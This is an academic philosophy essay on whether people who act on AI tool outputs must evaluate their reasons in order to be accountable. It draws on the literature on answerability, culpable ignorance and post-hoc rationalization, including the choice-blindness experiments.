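On the more plausible reading, an account can meet the standard even when the act turns out badly, as long as the person had good grounds for it. Suppose a doctor checks everything that can be checked and prescribes a drug that all the evidence supports, but the patient dies of an allergy that no test could have detected. Strictly speaking, her account excuses her rather than justifying the prescription. But the patient's family would have no complaint against her, and it would be odd to call her explanation morally unsatisfactory. The landlord's account is just as complete as hers, but the family that applied to him has good reason to complain about the conduct it describes.

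### Answering to the people affected

Babushkina leaves open to whom the adopter owes care in deciding. It might be the people who depend on her decision, every being with moral standing, or herself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that the people affected should be central to what we ask of someone who uses AI.

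Coeckelbergh starts from two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle: a person must be in control of what she does, and she must know what she is doing. For Aristotle, this knowledge includes knowledge of one's instrument, which philosophers have often overlooked. That gives people who use AI a reason to want some insight into how it works. But Coeckelbergh thinks these conditions cover only the agent's side. People are responsible *for* what they do, but they are also responsible *to* others, whom he calls "responsibility patients", meaning those who are acted upon. Someone affected by a decision can rightly ask for the reasons behind it, so the person who made it must be able to give them.

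Coeckelbergh's examples include a judge who relies on a system's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, without knowing how the system arrived at it. If she cannot explain the resulting sentence, he holds that in an important sense she does not know what she is doing, and that she also fails the defendant, who is entitled to an answer. Ignorance of one's tools could be a purely private failing, but the defendant can complain that he was owed an explanation.

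Like Porter and colleagues, Coeckelbergh thinks people should do the explaining, and he values technical explanations of a system because they help its users answer others. The judge only has to know enough to pick out what is relevant to the person asking. That person can also be a representative. If the adopter's animal is a wolf and has to be put down, somebody could demand an explanation on the animal's behalf, since it is affected too.

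But being affected by a decision cannot be enough to entitle someone to an explanation. A man who comes second in a job competition is seriously affected by the winner's decision to apply, but the winner owes him no explanation. Coeckelbergh says the person must ask "rightfully and reasonably", but this leaves much unsettled. It seems more plausible that someone can demand reasons when the decision-maker was obliged to take his interests into account, as the judge and the adopter were. Some forums that may demand an account, such as a disciplinary tribunal, were not affected themselves. They presumably ask for the sake of people who were affected or might be in future.

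Coeckelbergh also says that we may rightly ask a judge to explain her decision and a criminal to explain her actions. We expect the judge's explanation to justify the sentence, but we can insist on the criminal's explanation even though we hardly expect it to justify the crime.

An answer counts as a justification only if its reasons are good enough. Porter and colleagues suggest a test when they discuss the braking engineers, whose reasons are ones that "affected parties could not reasonably reject". The phrase echoes the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. The test is whether the people affected could reasonably reject the reasons, not whether they actually accept them, since a disappointed applicant might reject anything he was told and a child with a new pet might accept anything.

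One way to apply the test is to compare what each party stands to lose. Suppose the adopter says, "A program I knew nothing about called it a dog." Accepting that reason would expose the child to the risk of being bitten by a wolf, while rejecting it would require the adopter to wait until somebody had looked at the animal. Waiting is a small burden compared with that risk, so the child can reasonably reject the reason. If a vet had examined the animal and confirmed that it was a dog, the remaining risk would be tiny and the child would have much less reason to object.

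Pamuk criticises a political version of this test. She reports that Reuben Binns argued in 2018 that algorithmic systems must be justified by values nobody can reasonably reject. She objects that citizens then become passive recipients of justifications, because the standard is supposed to be beyond political dispute. She prefers that officials publicly defend their reasons, including controversial and partisan ones, and that citizens can question and sanction those officials.

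Her objection also has some force in private life. The adopter could apply the test in her head and decide that her family has no reasonable complaint, but she would probably be generous to herself. Her family might raise something she had not considered, such as the hamster. But their satisfaction cannot be the standard, since people can be too angry to listen or too polite to object. A sensible compromise is to keep reasonable rejection as the standard and treat actual questioning as the best way to find out whether an answer meets it.

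One person may not be able to give the whole explanation. Pamuk lists five things that a justification of a government system could cover: the individual decision, the decision rule, the choice of what the system should optimise, how well its developers trained it to do so, and its effects on society. She wants governments to concentrate on the last three. A claimant can reasonably ask a benefits officer why she stopped his payments. But the officer probably had no say in what the system optimises, so the claimant has to ask the people who chose that goal to justify it.

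### Justifying the decision instead

Several writers think it is a mistake to focus on the decision-maker. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, because nobody gets hurt. He thinks requiring AI to be explainable in general is as silly as requiring it of children. On his view, refusing a loan requires an explanation, so an opaque system should not make that decision. Deciding that a mole looks suspicious enough for a biopsy does not require one, and doctors themselves struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like.

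Robbins and Babushkina disagree less than it seems. Robbins uses the decision to settle when an explanation is due, but he also writes that anyone who cannot explain a decision capable of causing harm is doing wrong. Nor does he think that a good decision removes the need for an explanation. He imagines making a chess move because it would make the board look more balanced, when it is also the best move available. The move is justified, but nobody should take his advice on the next one. Similarly, a system might correctly label a man dangerous, but do so because of his race. Robbins concludes that we have to know which considerations led to the decision.

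Robbins disagrees with Coeckelbergh about who needs the explanation. He thinks it should go mainly to the person using the system, who has the expertise to accept or overrule the output. A loan applicant may be interested to hear about his debt-to-income ratio but unable to tell whether it was high enough to matter. The two views are compatible if the loan officer first uses the explanation to check the output and then gives the applicant reasons he can understand.

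Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that normative reasons alone can justify a decision, and that a reliable system whose decisions can be justified in this way deserves trust even if nobody can explain how it works. In their main example, a system that allocates scarce kidneys places a patient called Tom low in the queue, and he asks why. The usual technical answer comes from a simpler model fitted to the system's output afterwards. Babic and colleagues say that this gives Tom neither the system's actual reason nor a moral one, and that he should instead be told how his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival compare with those of the other patients. Society may also hold that his race or religion should never enter into the decision.

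They then make the case extreme. There are 100 patients in the queue. Fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and they fill places 1 to 50. The other fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and they fill places 51 to 100. Tom is Black and in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how his place could be justifiable. They do consider the possibility that the queue was drawn at random, which some people might accept as fair whatever the result. They think a lottery might be defensible for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances. (A fair lottery would produce this particular split about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom would be entitled to some suspicion.)

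The example shows that even this approach needs some facts about how a decision was made. If race must never enter into the decision, Tom's place is not fully justified until somebody has checked that it didn't. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification can draw on the process, the outcome or both, but they think an account of what motivated the decision-maker is unnecessary.

Babic and colleagues support this with the example of appeal courts. An appeal judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not try to discover the trial judge's real motives, which she may not know herself. But they add in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. They call this an extreme exception, yet it is also the case in which people most want the judge to answer for what she did.

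Another example from Babic and colleagues seems to count against their view. A child throws a rock at a window, and the parent asks for an explanation. The parent wants to know "why did you think that throwing the rock at the window was acceptable?", not how the child's arm moved. Babic and colleagues treat this as a request for normative reasons, but it is almost exactly Babushkina's question, because it asks what the child *thought*. Suppose breaking the window let someone escape a fire, but the child knew nothing about the fire. The fire might show that it was good that the window broke, but it would not answer the parent's question.

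Justifying an outcome and answering for one's conduct are different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Suppose Tom's low place on a kidney transplant list is fair because everyone above him needs a kidney more urgently, but the coordinator who confirmed the list did so because she dislikes him. An ethics committee that has never met her can justify his place, but that does not justify her conduct. Tom has no claim to a higher place, but he has a legitimate complaint about her, and the hospital has a reason to move her to other work.

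Now suppose that the coordinator checked everything she could, but a laboratory had swapped two blood samples, and Tom should have been near the top. Nobody can justify his place, but she can explain her own conduct very well. Babic and colleagues write that if a decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy. This goes too far if it includes the coordinator. The hospital has to ask what each person knew and why they acted as they did to find out who deserves blame, and the normative reasons for ranking patients do not include that information. Babic and colleagues themselves observe that we want to know people's motivations to decide whether to trust them in future.

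They are more convincing about the system, which has no motives to ask about, and about what Tom mostly wants. He is waiting for a kidney, and even a complete and truthful account of the coordinator's good intentions would not tell him whether he should be 57th on the waiting list.

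## Whether reasons must be evaluated before acting

The transplant coordinator who checked everything can explain herself well because she did the checking before Tom complained. If she had confirmed the list without reading it, she could not make up for that by reading it carefully before a hearing. Babushkina thinks the same is true of anybody who acts on an AI tool's output. She calls evaluating one's reasons while deciding "a necessary counterpart of accountability".

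Babushkina makes this claim in one sentence and does not lay out the steps. The following argument is a reconstruction, using premises that she either states or seems to rely on:

1. An accountable person owes others a morally satisfactory explanation of her action.
2. Such an explanation states her grounds for judging that the action was right.
3. Those must be grounds on which she actually decided.
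4. She can have decided on them in the required way only if she evaluated them while deliberating.
5. Therefore, she must have evaluated them while deliberating.

The first two premises are the standard that the adopter's answer to her family had to meet. The third excludes grounds she found later, for instance by looking up the classifier's test results after the animal had bitten the child. (People can't always tell which grounds they acted on, but that doesn't make invented ones acceptable.)

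The fourth premise is the doubtful one. Babushkina supports it by pointing to a gap between motivating and normative reasons. A person can know what is right and do something else, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Babushkina thinks the adopter can close the gap by examining her reasons for believing that the animal is a dog. This gives her some control over whether her decision turns out right, instead of leaving it to luck.

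If the argument works, the "must" in its conclusion means that evaluation is necessary because it is the only way to get an explanation that the person will owe. Similarly, a taxpayer who will have to prove her expenses in April must keep her receipts in July only because she can't get them later. Babushkina also gives reasons for evaluating that do not depend on anybody asking questions afterward.

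### The obligation to evaluate reasons

According to Babushkina, anyone who uses an AI output to make a decision must evaluate that output as a reason for action. The adopter must ask whether the percentage on the screen is a good reason to take the animal home. Since she has no other information, she must also ask what the classifier's apparent authority is based on.

Babushkina calls the obligation to evaluate one's reasons before acting moral, rational and epistemic. It is moral because it concerns what the adopter must do to reach a morally acceptable decision. It is rational because an adopter who doesn't evaluate her reasons bases her decision on something else, such as faith, emotion or luck. It is epistemic because it concerns her grounds for believing something, and it includes taking reasonable precautions against being deceived. For example, she should presumably be wary of a product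 called "Best Classification System Ever".

A person can fail in one of these respects without failing in the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) repeats Gideon Rosen's story of Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so he was not justified in believing that it was arsenic. Dorfman was careless about his evidence, but his failure to check did not wrong his wife. Carelessness about evidence seems to be a moral failing only when it puts somebody at risk. This fits Babushkina's justification for the obligation, which is that other people are vulnerable to the outcome of the decision.

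That suggests a person owes the evaluation to whoever depends on her decision, but Babushkina thinks the answer varies with one's theory of obligations. A Kantian would say she owes it to every being with moral standing, since moral principles have to be universal. F. H. Bradley thought all moral duties are essentially duties to oneself, so on his view she owes it to herself.

The difference matters most when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the adopter never considers whether the classifier is reliable but happens to bring home a friendly dog. Even if her child loves the dog, he has a complaint about the risk if she owed him an evaluation, but not if she owed it only to herself. Most people would say that a father who drives drunk with his children in the car has wronged them even if they get home safely, which suggests that the obligation is at least partly to the people at risk.

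### Taking the blame or preventing the harm

Babushkina thinks philosophers of responsibility, and writers on AI ethics after them, have focused too much on whom to blame after harm occurs. An adopter who thinks this way before deciding will ask whether it would be fair to blame her, given that she only followed the classifier's recommendation. If she is conscientious, she may resolve to accept the blame, live with the guilt and pay the animal shelter for any trouble. Babushkina objects that none of this commits the adopter to keeping a wolf out of the house, and contrasts this attitude with that of someone who mainly asks how to avoid bringing one home.

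A manager might write "I take full responsibility" under every shortlist his recruitment software produces without reading any of them. He may be sincere, and may even resign if the software turns out to have rejected everyone over 55. But the applicants would have been better off if he had read the shortlists.

While the manager is still deciding and has not yet acted, he can look for more evidence or change his mind, and any harm is only a possibility. Babushkina argues that AI tools enter at this stage, so we should ask what a responsible person does during it.

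Her contrast is perhaps too sharp. Somebody who expects blame has an incentive to be careful, as Bovens observed about officials. But the strength of that incentive depends on how much the person minds being blamed, and a company that can easily afford the fine may not mind much.

Preventing harm can also require accepting a tool's outputs without evaluating each one. Suppose a dosage tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, and doctors who reconsider its recommendations mostly replace good doses with worse ones. A doctor who only wanted to prevent harm would then follow the tool without reconsidering each dose. She would need reason to think the tool was that good, but she could establish that before seeing any patients. Babushkina's point about prevention is therefore a clearer argument for evaluating the tool than for evaluating every output.

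### People who never checked

The phrase "necessary counterpart of accountability" could mean that a person is accountable only if she evaluated her reasons, or that she can give a satisfactory explanation only if she did. On the first reading, the adopter could escape any obligation to the bitten child by making sure she never thought about the classifier. This is absurd, because she would owe people less the less she thought about their safety. On the second reading, the careless adopter still owes her family an explanation but has no good one to give.

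Babushkina means the second, although she makes this clear mainly in a footnote. There she says that AI tools can weaken a person's control over their own thinking and so prevent them from taking a responsible stance, but that the person is still responsible. She compares this with bad habits, which Bradley thought people were blameworthy for because they can in principle revise them. She says the same about stereotypes and other social scripts, which people are free to reject even though they can be hard to notice. So a clerk who accepts every recommendation out of habit can't use the habit as an excuse.

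The careless adopter can still be completely honest and say, "The tool's answer was 'dog,' and I never wondered whether it was right." But she can't show that she had good grounds, so Babushkina's conclusion holds only if a morally satisfactory explanation must show good grounds as well as be honest.

The law and ordinary morality have long dealt with people who act without thinking. In *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Randolph Clarke takes an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a workman mending a roof in a busy town throws slates into the street without looking. Clarke supposes that it never occurred to the workman that someone might be below. If he had looked, as he could and should have, he would have seen the passer-by who was injured. He owes that person an explanation, and "it didn't occur to me" is a weak one, even though it is true.

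Clarke adds that we can look or ask ourselves a question at will, but we can't see or realise something at will. This helps make sense of an obligation to evaluate reasons. The adopter can't decide to know that the classifier relies on snow, but she can ask how anyone knows that it works.

### Whether ignorance excuses the careless

There is a serious argument that the workman is not to blame, and it would also apply to many careless users of AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Since John didn't know what the button did, he seems to be to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. That would require some earlier failing, such as throwing away the instruction booklet without reading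 it.

But John may not have realised that throwing away the booklet was wrong. Then we have to look for a still earlier failing that makes him to blame for that ignorance. We can stop only when we find something he did while fully aware that, all things considered, he shouldn't do it. People rarely throw away instructions with that awareness. If the argument is sound, most people who do wrong out of ignorance are blameless, including most people who never thought to question an AI output.

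Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, calls the view behind this argument volitionism. On this view, a person's ignorance is her fault only if she knew at the time that she ought to find out more. On the rival view, attributionism, it is her fault whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. Suppose the manager with the recruitment software would have checked the shortlist if his daughter had applied. An attributionist can blame him for not checking it when other people's daughters applied, even if checking never occurred to him.

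Other philosophers relax the requirement of awareness. A belief that one is taking a risk might be enough, even if it is dormant at the time. Somebody who has clicked past many notices that a chatbot can make mistakes presumably believes that it can, whether or not she is thinking about it when she copies its answer. If dormant beliefs didn't count, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. William FitzPatrick argues that ignorance can also be culpable when it results from vices such as laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity. Neil Levy replies that a person who doesn't see these as vices has no reason, from her own point of view, to correct them, so it is unreasonable to expect her to.

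Clarke discusses people who care about others and have no relevant vice but still slip up. In one example, he promises his wife to buy milk on the way home, starts thinking about a philosophy paper and forgets. He thinks he is slightly to blame, although he did nothing wrong earlier and cares about his wife's breakfast, because his forgetting fell below the standard for someone with his abilities in that situation. Since the standard varies with the person, an engineer who knows how image classifiers fail would have a weaker excuse than the adopter for trusting one blindly.

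Clarke tests this against an example from Michael Zimmerman, a leading volitionist. Sam walks past a department store without knowing that he would have been its millionth customer and won a prize. We don't blame him for missing it, and Zimmerman infers that responsibility requires awareness. In Clarke's version, Sam has read in the morning paper that a mannequin in the window will raise its hand when the store is one customer short of a million. He sees the raised hand, fails to make the connection and walks on. His wife might now have a complaint, even though he is just as unaware of his opportunity.

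The adopter who could not have found out about the snow is like the original Sam. If she had read an article about wolf classifiers that detect only snow and then trusted one anyway, she would be more like the second Sam. Clarke explains the difference better than Zimmerman does. But his argument depends on our reactions to such cases, and a committed volitionist will say those reactions are mistaken.

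Even if the volitionists are right, careless people are still answerable. Volitionism is a theory of when people are to blame, and others can fairly ask for someone's reasons whether or not she is to blame. The workman would still have to tell the passer-by why he threw the slates.

### Good reasons without deliberation

The fourth premise is harder to defend when people act well without thinking, which none of the examples so far have covered. If a driver brakes because a child runs into the road, she can explain herself perfectly by saying "a child ran out". That was an excellent reason to brake, and she had no time to evaluate it.

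Even in slower decisions, people can act for reasons they aren't thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who goes to the park because she needs a break from work. She also believes that it is a nice place and that her friends often go there, and these beliefs can be among her reasons even if they aren't on her mind. Similarly, a doctor might rely on a dosage tool partly because she knows that her hospital tested it. If she mentions the tests afterwards, she is giving one of her actual reasons, even though she didn't consider it at the time.

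Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn as an example of someone who acts well despite deliberating badly. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery but believes this is stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to turn him in because he thinks it is right. When he gets the chance, he finds he can't, and he accuses himself of being weak-willed.

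Jonathan Bennett thought that Huck was too soft-hearted to turn Jim in. On Arpaly's preferred reading, Huck can't betray Jim largely because he has come to perceive him as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. On the raft the two talk, share the same superstitions and know much the same things, and at one point Huck is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. Arpaly holds that somebody deserves moral praise for a right action if she did it for the reasons that make it right. She doesn't have to know that they are the right reasons, or even that she is acting on them.

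Some philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paulina Sliwa would withhold praise from Huck because he didn't know he was doing the right thing and so couldn't do it intentionally. Zimmerman goes further and holds that Huck is blameworthy because he did what he believed was wrong.

If Arpaly is right, Huck acted on good grounds that he had never evaluated, which the fourth premise rules out. But if somebody had asked him to explain himself, he would have said that he was too weak to do the right thing, which is a poor explanation of a good deed. He couldn't have given his real reasons, although Arpaly can. His case therefore shows that people can act well without evaluating their reasons, but not that they can account for themselves without doing so. The driver is a bigger problem for Babushkina, because the driver can both act well and account for herself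 without evaluating her reasons.

Arpaly also describes a case where a sincere effort to do the right thing doesn't help. Ron would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish. He refrains because he wants to do what is right, and he believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not generally wrong to kill other people. He has followed his principles and reached the right answer by accident. Similarly, a recruiter who carefully checks whether the people on an AI-generated shortlist look like her existing staff has evaluated the output, but not in a way that gives her better reasons.

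Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue more generally that deliberation can't be necessary for acting on reasons. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. If doing anything for a reason required deliberating first, a person would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, and so on forever. So there must be other ways of thinking and acting for reasons. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that once we accept that these exist, we can see that they are everywhere, and that deliberation is a valuable tool for difficult situations.

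Evaluating reasons can lead to a similar regress. The adopter might ask a vet whether the classifier is any good, then check the vet's diploma, then telephone the university that issued it. At some point she has to rely on something she hasn't checked, so she can't owe her family an evaluation of every reason. But that doesn't mean she can skip them all. A building inspector can't keep checking her tape measure against other tape measures, but she still has to measure the stairs. The regress argument doesn't establish where to stop checking, and stopping at an unknown classifier seems much too early when its output decides whether a wolf moves in.

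### Answering for what one never chose

People hardly decide some aspects of how they use AI tools, such as which outputs they question. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that people are answerable for much that they never chose, including most of their beliefs and emotions, what they notice, and many of their unintentional omissions, because these usually reflect a judgement about what matters, even if spontaneous and misguided. It makes no sense to ask someone to justify her height, because height reflects no such judgement.

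Smith says that a person can be answerable without having consciously reflected on her reasons, and without remembering them. She only needs to have had reasons that we can reasonably expect her to defend. A person's stated beliefs also don't settle what her reasons are. Smith mentions a person who sincerely holds egalitarian views but still finds herself treating somebody's race as a reason not to hire him.

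Suppose a recruiter accepts her software's high scores for white applicants but looks for mistakes whenever it gives a Black applicant a high score. She never decided to do this and would be shocked to see a record of it. On Smith's view, it still makes sense to ask her to justify the difference, which is another reason to reject the idea that people are accountable only for what they evaluated. But Smith's test covers only whether it makes sense to ask for reasons, not whether the person has good ones, and the recruiter has none.

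### Weaker requirements than evaluation

The driver's explanation is good because her braking responded to reasons. She braked because there was a child in the road, and she would not have braked for a leaf. This suggests a weaker fourth premise, that a person's decision must have been sensitive to whether her grounds were true and supported the action, whether or not she stopped to evaluate them.

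This version preserves much of what Babushkina wanted from evaluation, because it excludes people who get things right by luck. It also avoids treating evaluation as the only way to ensure that one's reasons are sound. Clarke asks whether a father who has to move his car before three o'clock must set an alarm. The father doesn't necessarily need one, since people commonly just remember. Similarly, evaluating one's reasons is a good way to make sure they are sound, but experienced people often act on sound reasons without it.

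The weaker premise works less well when the tool is new to its user. The driver's reactions come from years of seeing what happens on roads. A radiologist who reacts to a faint shadow on an X-ray has learned from earlier cases which shadows turned out to be tumours. The adopter has no such experience with the classifier. She would have adopted a wolf just as willingly if the system had called it a dog, so her decision is responsive to the output, but it is responsive to the animal only if the classifier is. She can't judge that from how confident she feels. Unless she has somebody look at the animal, she has to find out something about the classifier.

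Huck's case differs in the same way. He had spent a long time with Jim, and what he perceived in that time made him act better than he would have by following his principles. The adopter has only a percentage from a program she doesn't know, so she has no similar experience that could correct her if she reasons badly.

Sometimes a person can evaluate a policy once and then follow it without deliberating. Suppose a doctor tests a dosage tool in January on 200 old cases for which she knows the right dose, and decides to follow it for everyone except patients with kidney disease. In June she prescribes the recommended dose to a patient with healthy kidneys without deliberating. If he asks why she trusted the tool, she can describe the tests and say that nothing about him suggested an exception. This explanation is satisfactory even though she evaluated her reasons five months before the decision.

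Philosophers use the term "tracing" for explaining someone's responsibility for an action by something she did earlier. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes a passage about a man whose act followed inevitably from his character and motives. He can still be responsible for it because his earlier choices helped make him the kind of man he was. The doctor's case is less dramatic, since she chose only a rule about doses in January.

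It is unclear how much she needs to have foreseen to be responsible. She knew in January that the tool would sometimes recommend a bad dose, but she didn't foresee that it would misread a decimal point on a scanned form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think a person is responsible for a consequence only if they believed that something of exactly that kind could happen, while others require only a more general belief that somebody might be harmed. The general version seems better here, because on the stricter version a doctor who adopted the tool with only the vaguest idea of how it might fail would be responsible for less than a colleague who had studied it.

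A policy also has to guide what the person does later. In an example of Clarke's, he notices one evening that his car has a very low tyre and leaves himself a note on the dresser. In the morning he overlooks the note, drives off and misses a meeting because the tyre goes flat. He thinks he is a little to blame, even though he had taken reasonable precautions. The doctor would be in a similar position if she forgot about the exception on a busy afternoon and gave a kidney patient the dose the tool recommended. She couldn't defend that prescription by citing her tests, since they were her reason for not relying on the tool in such cases.

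The tool may change too. If its developer updates it in March, the doctor's tests in January may tell her little about what it does in June. (Policies are harder to set for AI agents, because they have to cover steps that the person may never see.)

The user of a new tool has no policy to fall back on until she or somebody else has evaluated the tool. A hospital can test the dosage tool for all its doctors, who then need a reason to rely on the hospital's tests, and most of them have one. The fourth premise is plausible if we amend it to say that, with an unfamiliar tool, the user can have decided on good grounds only if she, or somebody she had reason to trust, had evaluated it before she acted. The adopter doesn't meet even this condition, which is less demanding than Babushkina's requirement that the evaluation be part of the person's own deliberation.

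### Consideration for the person affected

Another reason to evaluate an AI output applies even when doing so would neither prevent harm nor help prepare an explanation. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl (2023) discuss opaque systems used for decisions such as granting loans or parole. They argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. Roughly, the decision-maker must form her beliefs about the person properly, which is an epistemic duty, and respond properly to those beliefs, which is a practical one.

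Suppose a parole board refuses a prisoner because a system rated him as dangerous, and nobody on the board understands the rating. He really is dangerous, so the refusal protects the public, and he never asks for an explanation. The board still seems to have wronged him, because he was entitled to have it consider his case. The duty of consideration explains this more directly than an argument about what the board could have said if he had asked.

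This approach also gives a definite answer to Babushkina's question about who is owed the evaluation, at least where one person decides about another. It doesn't fit the adopter very well. Her decision puts her child at risk, but it is about the animal, and it would be odd to say her main failing was not giving the wolf's case due consideration.

The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) gives an example of what a person can lose when nobody considers her case. Students may qualify for favourable loan offers despite having no credit history. If a human adviser forgets to mention these offers, an applicant can say that she is a student and prove it. If an automated system doesn't request this information, she has no way to make it count. The post also notes that human attention can disadvantage an applicant, since an adviser may be less likely to lend to people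 of colour. The applicant has a claim to have the facts relevant to her application considered, and an adviser who focuses on her race isn't considering those facts.

It is less clear that a person has to look at every case. A bank with a million applications might decide in advance which facts should count, and let applicants raise anything the form left out with someone who can change the result. For a routine application this may well be enough. It would be a poor substitute for individual review in a parole hearing, where much more is at stake and the relevant facts are harder to list in advance.

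Generative AI makes it harder to tell whether anybody has considered a case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, discusses legal decision-makers under the heading "Thinking as a Non-Delegable Duty". It quotes the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's argument that the United States has gone furthest in disclosing how automated government systems work, because American due process requires officials to justify the outputs. The post asks whether it is legal and moral for generative AI to make such justifications so easy.

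An official who refused a claim used to have to think about it at least long enough to write down her reasons. Now a chatbot can write a polite, well-argued refusal letter from the file in a few seconds. If she signs the letter without reading it, nobody has considered the claim, and the reasons in the letter are not the ones for which she refused it, even if they are all true and together justify the refusal.

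## Reasons given only after the act

The official who signed the chatbot's letter could read it the next day and agree with every word. Suppose instead that she refused a claim for housing benefit because a fraud-detection system marked it as high-risk, without opening the file. When the claimant complains, she opens it and finds that he had £18,400 in savings, above the £16,000 limit. She now has a good reason for the refusal, but it played no part in her decision.

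She would be in a better position if she had seen his bank statement beforehand but hadn't written anything down. There would then be nothing wrong with mentioning the savings afterwards, because she would be giving a reason she had acted on. An account comes after the act anyway, and a person can meet the requirement to give the grounds on which she actually decided without having stated them at the time.

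If she hadn't opened the file before refusing the claim, she has found a new reason, and she can say so: "I refused your claim because the system flagged it, and I should have looked first. I have looked now, and your savings are over the limit." This is a fairly good answer because it justifies the refusal and admits that her conduct was poor, and the claimant can dispute either part.

She could also say, "I refused your claim because your savings were over the limit." His savings were over the limit, but this is a rationalization, since she presents a reason she found later as the one she acted on. It may not harm the claimant if he didn't qualify anyway. But he now believes that somebody read his file before refusing his claim, so he has no reason to ask about the system. If the system flags people with foreign surnames, other claimants with £300 in the bank are losing their benefit, and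 her answer helps to hide this.

Reasons found afterwards can therefore justify the decision but not the officer's conduct, as with the transplant coordinator who disliked Tom. This distinction can be hard to apply because people don't always know which reasons they acted on.

### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the best-known evidence that the reasons people give after an act often aren't what caused it. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

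In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Memorising the relevant pair raised the share who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or they liked the box.

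Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by working out a plausible cause, not by observing how they reached them. One piece of evidence is that outsiders make the same mistakes. In one study, students read an extract from a novel, either with or without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. Of those who read it with the passage, 86% said the passage had increased the emotional impact, though it had made no detectable difference. Those who read it without the passage predicted the same effect, so both groups were probably relying on the same theory about what upsets readers.

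On this view, people can still report their reasons correctly when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. A doctor who prescribes a drug because a dosage tool recommended it can probably say so, but a recruiter who prefers an applicant because the applicant's name was at the top of the screen probably can't identify that as the reason.

These studies don't tell us how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

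The usual reading of the stocking study also faces a philosophical objection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. Suppose one shopper chose the last pair because it felt softest to her. Its position may explain why it felt that way, but softness was still her motivating reason, and she reported it correctly. This seems right, but the stockings were identical, so her reason was a poor one, and she couldn't have known that by examining her own mind. Similarly, the recruiter may be right that the applicant's experience impressed her, without knowing that the order of the list made it look more impressive.

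Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% by any measure. Most gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and these explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real choices. The researchers call this "choice blindness".

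Some explanations could only have been made up on the spot. A person who had picked a blonde woman, for example, might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other explanations could only be about the original choice, as when someone looking at a solemn face said he had chosen her because she smiled. Some people therefore recovered a real reason even under these conditions.

The same group later ran a version with jam and tea. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

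However, people may notice more than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a computer version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and the program swapped eight of each person's choices. They reported 56.4% of the swaps at once, and the total rose to 92.1% after the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected trials. A separate group of 23 people, who chose between faces, reported 59.8% at once and 71.7% in total. In the first experiment, participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures they said nothing about.

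Ten people in that experiment never mentioned a swap at the time. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway. One looked surprised at the first two swaps and then calmly explained why they had picked the picture.

Eight swaps on a screen are easier to notice than three done by sleight of hand, so this doesn't prove that the participants in 2005 noticed theirs. But it suggests that some of what looked like self-deception was politeness. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) found that people reported swaps more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This is a different problem for accountability, because it means that people will knowingly give reasons they didn't have when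 the situation seems to call for some, as when a form has a compulsory box marked "reasons for decision".

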